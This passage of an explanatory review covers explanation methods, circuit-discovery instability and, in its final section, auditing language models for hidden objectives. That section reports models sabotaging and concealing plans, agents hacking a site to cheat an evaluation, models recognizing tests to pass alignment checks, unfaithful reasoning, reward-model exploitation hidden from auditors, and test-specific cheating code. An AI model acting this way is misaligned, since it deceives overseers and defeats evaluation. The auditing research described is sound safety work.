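Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers warned some participants in advance about possible spurious signals. Without an explanation, both warned and unwarned participants gave spurious models a median rating of 4. Among unwarned participants, each type of explanation lowered the median to 3, so the explanations made them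 more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the models. Among warned participants, the median was 2 with TCAV and 3 with SmoothGrad or the training-image rankings.

### Watermarks that the model had not learned to use

A more recent experiment suggests that false alarms are a general problem with image attributions. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In a second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, so it gave no information about the animal. A third had no watermarks.

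The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. Their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar test images to 0.79 on images where the watermark was uninformative. But all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network, including those trained on images without it. The presence of the watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to the watermark's area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

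Some of the importance given to an uninformative watermark may be legitimate, because a good network could use the watermark's appearance to subtract it from the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues tested this and found little difference between networks trained with uninformative watermarks and networks trained without watermarks. They conclude that attributions mostly follow whatever stands out in the test image.

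This casts doubt on a well-known success from 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to show that a classifier recognized horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same settings and got maps that highlighted watermarks whether or not the network relied on them. The map alone therefore could not establish that the horse classifier relied on the watermark, though it may well have. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) nevertheless treats detecting shortcuts by attribution as well established and only removing them as an open problem.

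### A signal that people may not see

In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, maps from spurious and clean models differed even on images without the artefact. When the artefact was a tag, three of the four methods gave similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42 between the two models' maps on these images. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure because nothing in the maps indicated a tag, but the differences could still contain information that a person can't interpret.

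Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human judge with a classifier. They used two data sets of simple shapes and three artefacts: a small square, a stripe and random noise. For each artefact they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could tell if explanations from the remaining models came from a spurious or a clean one, where guessing would be right half the time.

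| Explanation | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Influential training images | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Concepts extracted from the model | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

With Integrated Gradients, the classifier beat guessing even on artefact-free images from unaffected classes. It was 59% to 69% accurate on these images for the first data set and 98% to 100% for the second, although Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in the second set's maps that a person could use. These figures are for single explanations, so an auditor who combined many explanations of the same model might do better.

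The two studies reach different conclusions largely because they set different tasks. Adebayo and colleagues' participants had to notice an unfamiliar fault in a model, whereas Cardozo and colleagues' classifier was trained on labelled explanations from 70 models with the fault it had to detect. An auditor could create such examples only by planting an artefact in new models, and would need to suspect a particular artefact first. The classifier might also have detected effects of the altered training data other than reliance on the artefact. Cardozo and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that attributions contain information about spurious features, but an auditor with one model and no labelled examples can't yet extract it.

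### Scoring explanations on real cases

If two explainers name different features for the same decision, an auditor needs a way to choose between them. One common check changes the features an explanation names and measures how much the model's output changes. The check favours explainers that work the same way it does. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows that LIME, SHAP and gradients are each the best possible explainer under some version of the check.

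Their alternative, AXE, uses only real cases. For each decision, it takes the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the $k$ cases most similar on those features alone. It then predicts the decision from the model's decisions on those cases. The AXE score is the share of decisions it predicts correctly.

Suppose applicants form four equal clusters, centred on $(2,2)$, $(-2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,-2)$, and the model approves anyone whose first feature is positive. If an explanation names the first feature, AXE finds applicants who got the same decision, and the explanation scores about 1. If it names the second, AXE finds a mixture of approvals and rejections, and the score is about 0.5. The older check gives both explanations zero if it makes only small changes to an applicant at $(2,2)$, because none of them changes the decision. Changes large enough to do so are more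 likely to create inputs unlike the data.

Rawal and colleagues tried AXE on ten models disguised by the method of Slack and colleagues. Explanations naming the protected feature scored between 0.955 and 1, and those naming a decoy scored between 0.68 and 0.77. AXE scored the correct explanation higher for all ten models, while two versions of the older check failed in 10 of 20 tests. But Rawal and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand, each naming a single feature, and the models were so extreme that comparing outcomes between groups would expose them anyway.

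Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, use AXE to examine whether explanations can tell equally good models apart. They point out that many existing benchmarks discourage this because they don't reward explanations for showing how the models differ. For a linear model, these benchmarks compare the signs or ranks of an explanation's scores with those of the coefficients. An explanation that ranks the first feature higher therefore gets full marks whether the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.5 and 0.3.

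AXE can distinguish models that make different predictions on real cases. If models always agree on those cases, AXE gives any explanation the same score for each model, because it uses only their predictions. In the example of two features that are always equal, it would accept either feature as the explanation for either model. The problem remains when features are strongly correlated but not equal. In the earlier example of a model that approves applicants who are above average on one of two features with a correlation of 0.95, an explanation naming only the unused feature could still score about 0.9. Rawal and colleagues argue that explanations can help select among honest models that rely on different features, but they present no experiment with such models.

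AXE and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also concern different uses of an explanation. For one prediction of diabetes, SHAP's explanation scored higher on AXE than those of LIME and two gradient methods. SHAP could still do little better than guessing at how a decision would change if the patient's data changed, because features that help predict a decision don't necessarily show this.

### Confirming a suspicion and searching without one

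An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a particular feature can usually get better evidence by changing that feature than by computing attributions. For example, the auditor can add a tag to an X-ray, or change the branch on a loan application, and see whether the output changes. The main difficulty is changing the feature without affecting anything else.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of test for text classifiers and also searches for patterns the classifier may wrongly rely on. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of a certain word, each as a short piece of code. The system keeps patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then checks whether the classifier tends to predict that label when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. For the patterns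 that remain, another language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and the system measures how much the classifier's probability for the label falls.

They applied this to MNLI, a data set for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in MNLI (odds ratio 2.86), but this doesn't show that a given classifier uses it. The edits confirmed nine of ten patterns for the language model BERT and six for a related model, RoBERTa. RoBERTa didn't depend on the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used, so the data alone could not have shown which patterns either model relied on. The tests confirmed no patterns on a sentiment task. The search can find only patterns that a language model can propose and write as code, and the quality of the edits depends on the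 models that write and check them.

Searching with attributions is harder because the artefact usually has to appear in the inputs that the auditor inspects. If 1% of X-rays have a hospital tag, an auditor who examines 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no tag. A missing artefact can also cause errors. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognize sheep by a patch added to the training images, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. An attribution map of such a mistake couldn't show the missing patch, but tracing the mistake back to influential training images revealed it. Other faults, such as sensitivity to geometric transformations, have no location to highlight. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists this sensitivity as a blind spot of attribution methods.

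Some methods rely less on luck because they analyse many maps together. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, which groups similar maps to reveal the distinct strategies a model uses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) instead ranks image regions by importance over a whole data set and tests whether the rankings differ between three models. Either method can direct an auditor to a suspicious group of images or a suspicious region, which the auditor can then test by intervention.

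A search might also detect a shortcut without identifying it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained image models with an artificial shortcut present at 11 rates. As the models relied on it more, their attributions to real concepts became weaker. For the paper's own method, the correlation between these attributions and the models' performance without the shortcut was 0.85 on one data set and 0.82 on another. None of three versions of a rival method tracked reliance consistently. An unusually low total attribution to real concepts could therefore be a sign of a shortcut, but the auditor would need comparable models to know what total is normal.

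The lender's supervisor has an easier search than an auditor of images or text, because a loan application has a fixed list of named fields. The supervisor can change each field, including the branch, and rerun the model. Changing one field at a time can still miss a rule that depends on several fields together, and 20 fields give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to test. An aim hidden in a language model is not an input feature, so it is not on any such list.

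## Competing accounts of the mechanism inside a neural network

An auditor can look for a hidden aim in a language model by examining the inside of the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which internal parts produce a behaviour and what each part computes. Internal evidence can answer some questions that inputs and outputs leave open, such as which of two features a simple model uses when their values are always equal. But many different accounts of the mechanism can fit a single network, even when the auditor has the weights and can change any internal value.

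### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. The usual test case is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 MLP blocks, which process it at each word. Researchers treat these components as a graph with 32,491 edges, each carrying one component's output to a later component.

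They first choose a measure of the behaviour, such as how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John". They run the model on the original prompt $x$ and on a corrupted prompt $x_{\text{corr}}$, for example one in which Mary gives the drink. Then they run the original prompt again, but replace the signal on one edge with its value from the corrupted run. This is called activation patching. If $Y$ is the measure and $M_e$ the signal on edge $e$, the edge's score is

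$$S(e)=Y\bigl(x,\,M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\bigr)-Y\bigl(x,\,M_e(x)\bigr)$$

If patching an edge lowers the measure from 3 to 1, the edge scores −2. Researchers average the scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest effects.

Researchers then check the resulting circuit by holding everything outside it at the values from the corrupted prompt. Suppose the full model's measure is −3 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the original, a difference of 6 points. If the circuit alone recovers 4.8 of those points, its faithfulness is 4.8/6, or 0.8. Finally, they interpret the circuit, for instance by showing that one attention head detects the repeated name.

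This check tests whether the circuit is sufficient. Researchers test whether it is necessary by disabling it and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

Patching every edge of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs of the model. Faster methods estimate each score by multiplying the change in an edge's signal by the slope of the output with respect to that signal. A popular refinement averages the slope along a path between the original and corrupted prompts, which is Integrated Gradients applied to internal edges instead of input features. These methods are therefore forms of attribution and involve similar choices. The corrupted prompt serves the same purpose as SHAP's reference data. A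 patched run also combines signals from two prompts in a way that perhaps no real prompt would, much like an off-data input.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) prove in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the refinement can rank edges in the wrong order. Suppose the input moves from the corrupted to the original prompt as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. One edge carries the signal $\alpha^3$ and adds the square of that signal to the output, so its total contribution is 1. Another carries the signal $\alpha$ and adds 0.8 times that signal, so its total contribution is 0.8. Integrated Gradients scores them 0.5 and 0.8, which ranks the less important edge first. Wu and colleagues instead weight each slope by how much the signal changes at that point, which gives the correct scores of 1 and 0.8.

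### 45,000 accounts of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria leave only one explanation of a behaviour. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

The first of two strategies was to find a circuit and then interpret it. A circuit passed if it gave the right answer on all the test data with the rest of the network removed. An interpretation assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron, and it passed if the gates' values were consistent with the neurons' activations. In the tiny XOR network, 85 circuits passed, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 accounts.

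A single neuron can have two valid interpretations. Suppose it adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. An analyst who counts both 1 and 2 as "true" will conclude that the neuron computes OR, while one who counts only 2 as "true" will conclude that it computes AND. Both interpretations are consistent with every activation.

The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that could implement it. The criterion is stricter because it involves intervening on the network. Researchers change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the matching change in the neurons, and compare the outputs. A match is perfect if the outputs agree after every such change. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so they could not determine from these interventions which algorithm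 the network used.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Adding a connection that makes no difference to a working circuit creates another working circuit, which is counted separately. XOR also has only four cases, so it is an easy test to pass. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute up to four functions at once, the number of accounts fell. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, but they didn't measure how much those circuits differed.

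### Repeating the search in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers repeat the search and compare the circuits they find. They usually measure overlap as the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 edges.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) report this average overlap in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for circuits found on resampled prompts. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. Overlap was higher, about 0.8, when they generated new data sets of the same kind or paraphrased the prompts.

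Changes in settings could matter much more. On a task that requires naming a later year, two choices of settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the chat version of Llama. These circuits shared only three edges, although each reproduced the model's answer on about 80% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues caution that instability doesn't prove that several good explanations exist, since it can also come from noisy estimates. Their results also show that some of the unstable circuits reproduced the model poorly, so they are hardly competing explanations of it. For indirect object identification in the basic Llama model, circuits from resampled prompts disagreed with the model on 66% of inputs and had an average overlap of 0.39. Circuits from newly generated data sets disagreed with it on only 15% and had an average overlap of 0.86. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit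 stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

Better scoring solves part of the problem. The method of Wu and colleagues gave circuits that were at least as stable under resampling as those from the standard method, including in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. But better scoring can't remove the differences they found between prompts. When they found a separate circuit for each prompt in a grammar task, the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups according to the prompts' wording, with almost no overlap between the groups. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which covers models including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B, circuits found on one variant of a task often failed on another. These results are compatible with the high overlap under paraphrasing, because those circuits came from averages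 over whole data sets, which can hide differences between prompts.

A stable circuit can also be uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits of whole components were consistent across examples, but disabling one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as disabling the unrelated task's own circuit. Circuits of individual neurons were specific to their task but varied between examples.

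### What two auditors would write

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much this instability would affect an audit report. The study covered 15,840 combinations of published settings for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. It converted each circuit into a short statement that a company could file under the EU AI Act, giving the mechanism's main layers and size.

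Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the mechanism in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

Much of the 73% reflects circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges and was part of the statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random sets of edges. The circuits therefore contain information about the model, but two competent auditors could still easily contradict each other. However, the study weights every combination of settings equally, and real auditors would probably favour some. Mahale also notes that nobody has tested whether the result holds for larger models.

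### Different mechanisms or different descriptions

Two accounts can differ because they describe different models. Apicella and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bogaert and colleagues, who showed that language models with similar accuracy but different settings can give substantially different explanations for the same text. Caraker and colleagues also report that attributions are unstable when based on attention weights, which a language model uses to combine information from different words. As with retrained tabular models, each explanation may be correct for its own model. Apicella and colleagues add that attributions don't establish what happens inside a model, so two models with matching attributions could still compute their answers differently.

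The experiments on wording suggest that a single model may use different mechanisms for different prompts. If so, the accounts are compatible, and an auditor needs all of them.

Competing accounts of a mechanism sometimes differ only in description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives two ways to turn one faithful circuit into another without changing the network. An analyst can describe a component's activity in different coordinates, or add a variable that has no effect on the output.

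In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and only the frequency of the words varied. The circuits had different edges, but edges specific to one frequency range also helped with words from the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests did detect a difference in small models trained to use two separate rules, so they weren't simply too weak to find one.

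Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, much as the lasso picks one of several correlated features. In contrast, Mahale found almost no relationship between how different circuits behaved. But Mahale varied the search method and the size of the circuits, while Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only the words.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that a model contains several separate mechanisms. They searched GPT-2 small for circuits that share few edges. Two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, had only 96 edges in common (an overlap of 4.1%), yet each identified the right name every time when all other edges were set to zero. Across 20 such circuits, only 11 edges appeared in every one. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism is responsible for the task.

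Their own results suggest that the shared edges matter more than this implies. Those 11 edges alone achieved over 90% accuracy, and three of them achieved 86.7%. When the researchers excluded these three, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. Disabling the first circuit left 93% of the second one's edges in place, but the model then chose the right name only 46% of the time. The two circuits are therefore not independent backups. Either the edges they share are essential, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit once the first is disabled.

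Chen and colleagues show that the three edges are not needed for every prompt. When they split the task by the order of the names, they found working circuits without those edges for each order. In the full model, removing any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so an auditor who tested one edge at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%.

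### Does an audit need a single explanation?

Suppose components A and B each supply the right name, and the model needs only one of them to answer. A search for sufficient circuits could return A alone or B alone. The table compares what three accounts predict when an auditor disables one or both components.

| Disabled | Model answers correctly | "A does it" | "B does it" | "Either is enough" |
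|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No | No | No |

Each of the two accounts based on a single component makes a wrong prediction, while the third account's predictions are all correct. An auditor can therefore choose among the three by running the interventions for which their predictions differ.

Some researchers think that several explanations can coexist as long as each helps people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues describe this position and compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defends a version of this view, treating an explanation as a simplified model that should answer a stated set of questions, including what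 would happen after particular interventions.

The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to find responses to social emotions in a dead fish. Interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomized network, because a good fit alone is not enough to validate an explanation.

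Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want stricter causal standards and summarize their objection as "Validation is not identification". A circuit that passes a test may be right, but other circuits could pass the same test. They audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed to single out one causal explanation. They ask researchers to state these assumptions and test at least one, but don't require a unique explanation.

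Méloux and colleagues discuss causal abstraction, a more demanding standard that requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because that could mean rejecting a completely different account for having one extra node.

Stricter criteria seem to make accounts more alike. In one experiment in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, the lowest overlap between circuits was 0.06 when the circuits only had to perform the task. It rose to 0.34 when they had to match the model's full range of output probabilities. An overlap of 0.34 is still far from agreement on one circuit, and a criterion strict enough to leave only one might require an explanation almost as complicated as the network.

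For an audit, the useful view has the better case, provided that the auditor tests the predictions that matter. Choosing the wrong account does no harm if both accounts predict the same result for every intervention, but it can if their predictions match only for the interventions somebody has tried. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit found on one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead. Similarly, a lender that disabled component A to stop its model using applicants' sex would achieve nothing if component B supplied the same information.

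Rare behaviour is the hardest to test in this way. A circuit that explains 80% of the variation in a behaviour can leave out a rule that affects one prompt in a thousand. To measure how often auditors miss such rules, researchers need models whose rules they already know, such as models with a planted objective.

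## Finding hidden objectives and unstated reasons in language models

A language model can do what its developers want for reasons they would reject. Anthropic's *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) tested models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. In one transcript, a user cited a security policy to get such a model to approve an unauthorized deployment. The model looked up the policy, found that it didn't exist and refused. But it had written in its reasoning that if the request was a test, refusing might build trust and win it more autonomy for sabotage later.

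Misaligned reasoning means producing an acceptable output for reasons like these. A less dramatic example is a model that gives good answers because it expects a grader to reward them. The grader is the person or program that scores answers during training, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pursuing a score can also lead to plainly unacceptable behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. An investigator could recognize that behaviour as unacceptable without knowing the agents' reasons. When a model answers well to please its grader, its answers show no sign of a problem.

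### When two aims earn the same score

Suppose model $H$ gives the answer that the evidence best supports, and model $G$ gives the answer it expects the grader to score highest. If the grader is right about every test question, both models give the same answers. They belong to the same Rashomon set, and their scores can't show which of them the developer has trained:

$$\frac{P(H\mid\text{scores})}{P(G\mid\text{scores})}=\frac{P(H)}{P(G)}\times\frac{P(\text{scores}\mid H)}{P(\text{scores}\mid G)}$$

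The last fraction is 1, so the tests should not change the developer's opinion, and neither should a thousand more of the same kind.

Training can favour $G$. If the grader is wrong about 2% of training questions, $H$ earns full marks on 98% of the questions and $G$ on all of them. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring model will keep $G$. This is worse than the lender's problem, where the two features were always equal and selecting for accuracy favoured neither model.

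The developer can also tell the models apart using questions the grader gets wrong, because $H$ and $G$ will answer them differently. A random sample of 149 questions has a 95% chance of including at least one. But identifying it requires correct answers from a better grader than the one used in training, and for the hardest questions there may not be one.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that the model had mainly become better at recognizing tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass.

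### One set of weights, but no list of aims

The comparison with credit models is incomplete because a developer has the weights of the one model it trained, so it can change the model's internal activity as well as compare scores. Anthropic's interpretability team identified a direction in Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that was associated with recognizing tests, and subtracted it while the model ran. According to Nanda and colleagues, the rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to roughly 8%, a difference that the test scores had not shown.

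The 8% may not be the rate in ordinary use. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the real rate could be higher. It also put the network into a state that might never occur on its own, so the real rate could be lower. Perturbation explainers have a similar problem, because they use inputs that no applicant would submit.

The comparison also understates how hard it is to know which aims to test for, since the aims a language model might have, unlike the fields of a loan application, are not on any list. A model might try to please the grader, please the user, avoid retraining or favour one country. Each of these aims has many variants, and a model could have several at once. An intervention can test whether a model has a particular aim, but somebody has to suspect that aim first. Finding a circuit for the behaviour may not identify the aim either, since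 several accounts of the mechanism can fit one network.

### Reading the reasons a model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is the simplest way to look for a bad reason, but like other explanations, it may not match the process behind the answer. A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it matches that process.

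Researchers can test this by editing the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers truncated Claude models' reasoning, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same after they insert a mistake into a crucial step, the written steps may not have determined it. But a model can also correct the mistake silently, so a single unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the written steps didn't matter.

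Another test adds a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. Researchers ask each question with and without the cue, keep the cases where the answer switches to the suggested one, and count how often the reasoning mentions the cue. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers switch, and repeated runs without the cue show that 20 would have switched by chance. If the reasoning mentions the cue in 60 of the 200, the raw rate is 30%. But the cue caused only about 180 of the switches, so a fairer estimate is 60 of 180, or 33%.

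*Lie to Me* cites one study of this kind that compared three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, with models not trained to reason at length. The reasoning models were substantially more faithful, but the study used only one multiple-choice test and only cues about the user's opinion. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding any cues. One sign is a model that gives the same answer to two contradictory yes-or-no questions, with a different argument each time. If a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the names are swapped, at least one of its arguments is probably a rationalization. Reasoning models did better on these tests too, but were still not entirely faithful.

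Unstated reasons also appear in newer models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave an odd number. When they added an instruction that showed a reward for even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. This is an extreme case, because the model replied with only a number, which left little room for reasons. The effect also depended on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

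An auditor doesn't need every explanation to be complete. If a model's reasoning mentions a bad reason in a quarter of the cases that reason affects, and the omissions are independent, an auditor who reads ten affected cases has a 94% chance of finding at least one mention. But a model that systematically leaves out a certain reason could omit it in all ten. *Lie to Me* describes research that distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, because reasoning can look faithful while omitting the factor a monitor needs.

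Language models' reasoning appears to be getting harder to monitor in some respects. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model needs written steps to solve a hard problem, those steps are visible to a monitor, but less is visible as more of the work happens internally. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

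### A model trained to exploit its grader

To test how well auditors detect hidden aims, researchers plant an aim in a model and ask people who don't know about it to investigate. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025, on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited flaws in reward models, the programs that often grade a model's outputs during training.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model acquired this aim in two stages of training. It was first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate, to harmful ones, such as avoiding telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. A recipe that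 includes chocolate is usually an acceptable answer, so the misalignment in that example is almost entirely in the model's reasoning.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model and three found the objective. Even if the teams were a random sample of auditors, three successes in four would be compatible with any true success rate from 19% to 99%. The same people cannot repeat the test because they now know the answer.

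AI agents can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) let an agent question the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis and stopped looking. The rate rose to 42% when another program ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings.

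That is about what four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would achieve if somebody could always recognize a correct report, since $1-0.87^4$ is 43%. In a real audit, somebody also has to work out which report is correct. Anthropic also acknowledges that it developed the agent on the same test it used to measure success, which may have made the results better than they would be on a new model.

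Internal tools and searches of the training data were both key to these successes, but the two are hard to separate. The main internal tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many simpler features that people can often label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it helped the earlier agents only when the autoencoder's training data included the documents about the invented study. It may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way of searching those documents.

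### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

One planted objective can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

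An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it could make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools also used only the audited model's inputs and outputs. The success rate rose to 58.0% when a second language model wrote many varied openings for texts and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. The rate was 53.2% when the audited model wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when its answers were forced to start with chosen words. These techniques gave almost no benefit when the agent had to write the prompts itself. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

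The table gives the average effect of adding one of five internal tools to ordinary conversation.

| How researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Each row covers 14 models, so the average effect over all 56 is close to zero. One tool partly explains this poor result. It pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, but its answers then often described faults the model didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The agent's success rate with this tool was only 22.3%, while the other four tools averaged about 38% to 39%, roughly three points above conversation alone.

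Internal tools did help with some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs through conversation alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with a language model trained to describe internal activity, and 15 with either of two external tools. For the model that flattered Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped, but having the model write user messages worked in 15 of 16 runs for one version and 14 for another. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

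Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents could easily verify a good hypothesis but had trouble thinking of one. When one model couldn't solve a programming problem, it cheated by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The sparse autoencoder highlighted features related to the format of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong clue, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

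The success rates may overstate what an auditor could do with a real model. Narrow extra training tends to leave traces that are easy to find, while a naturally acquired aim might be more diffuse. Every model in the collection also had a planted behaviour, so the results include no false-alarm rate. An agent that always makes ten guesses would also make ten about a model with no planted behaviour. However, the auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might use the same tools better.

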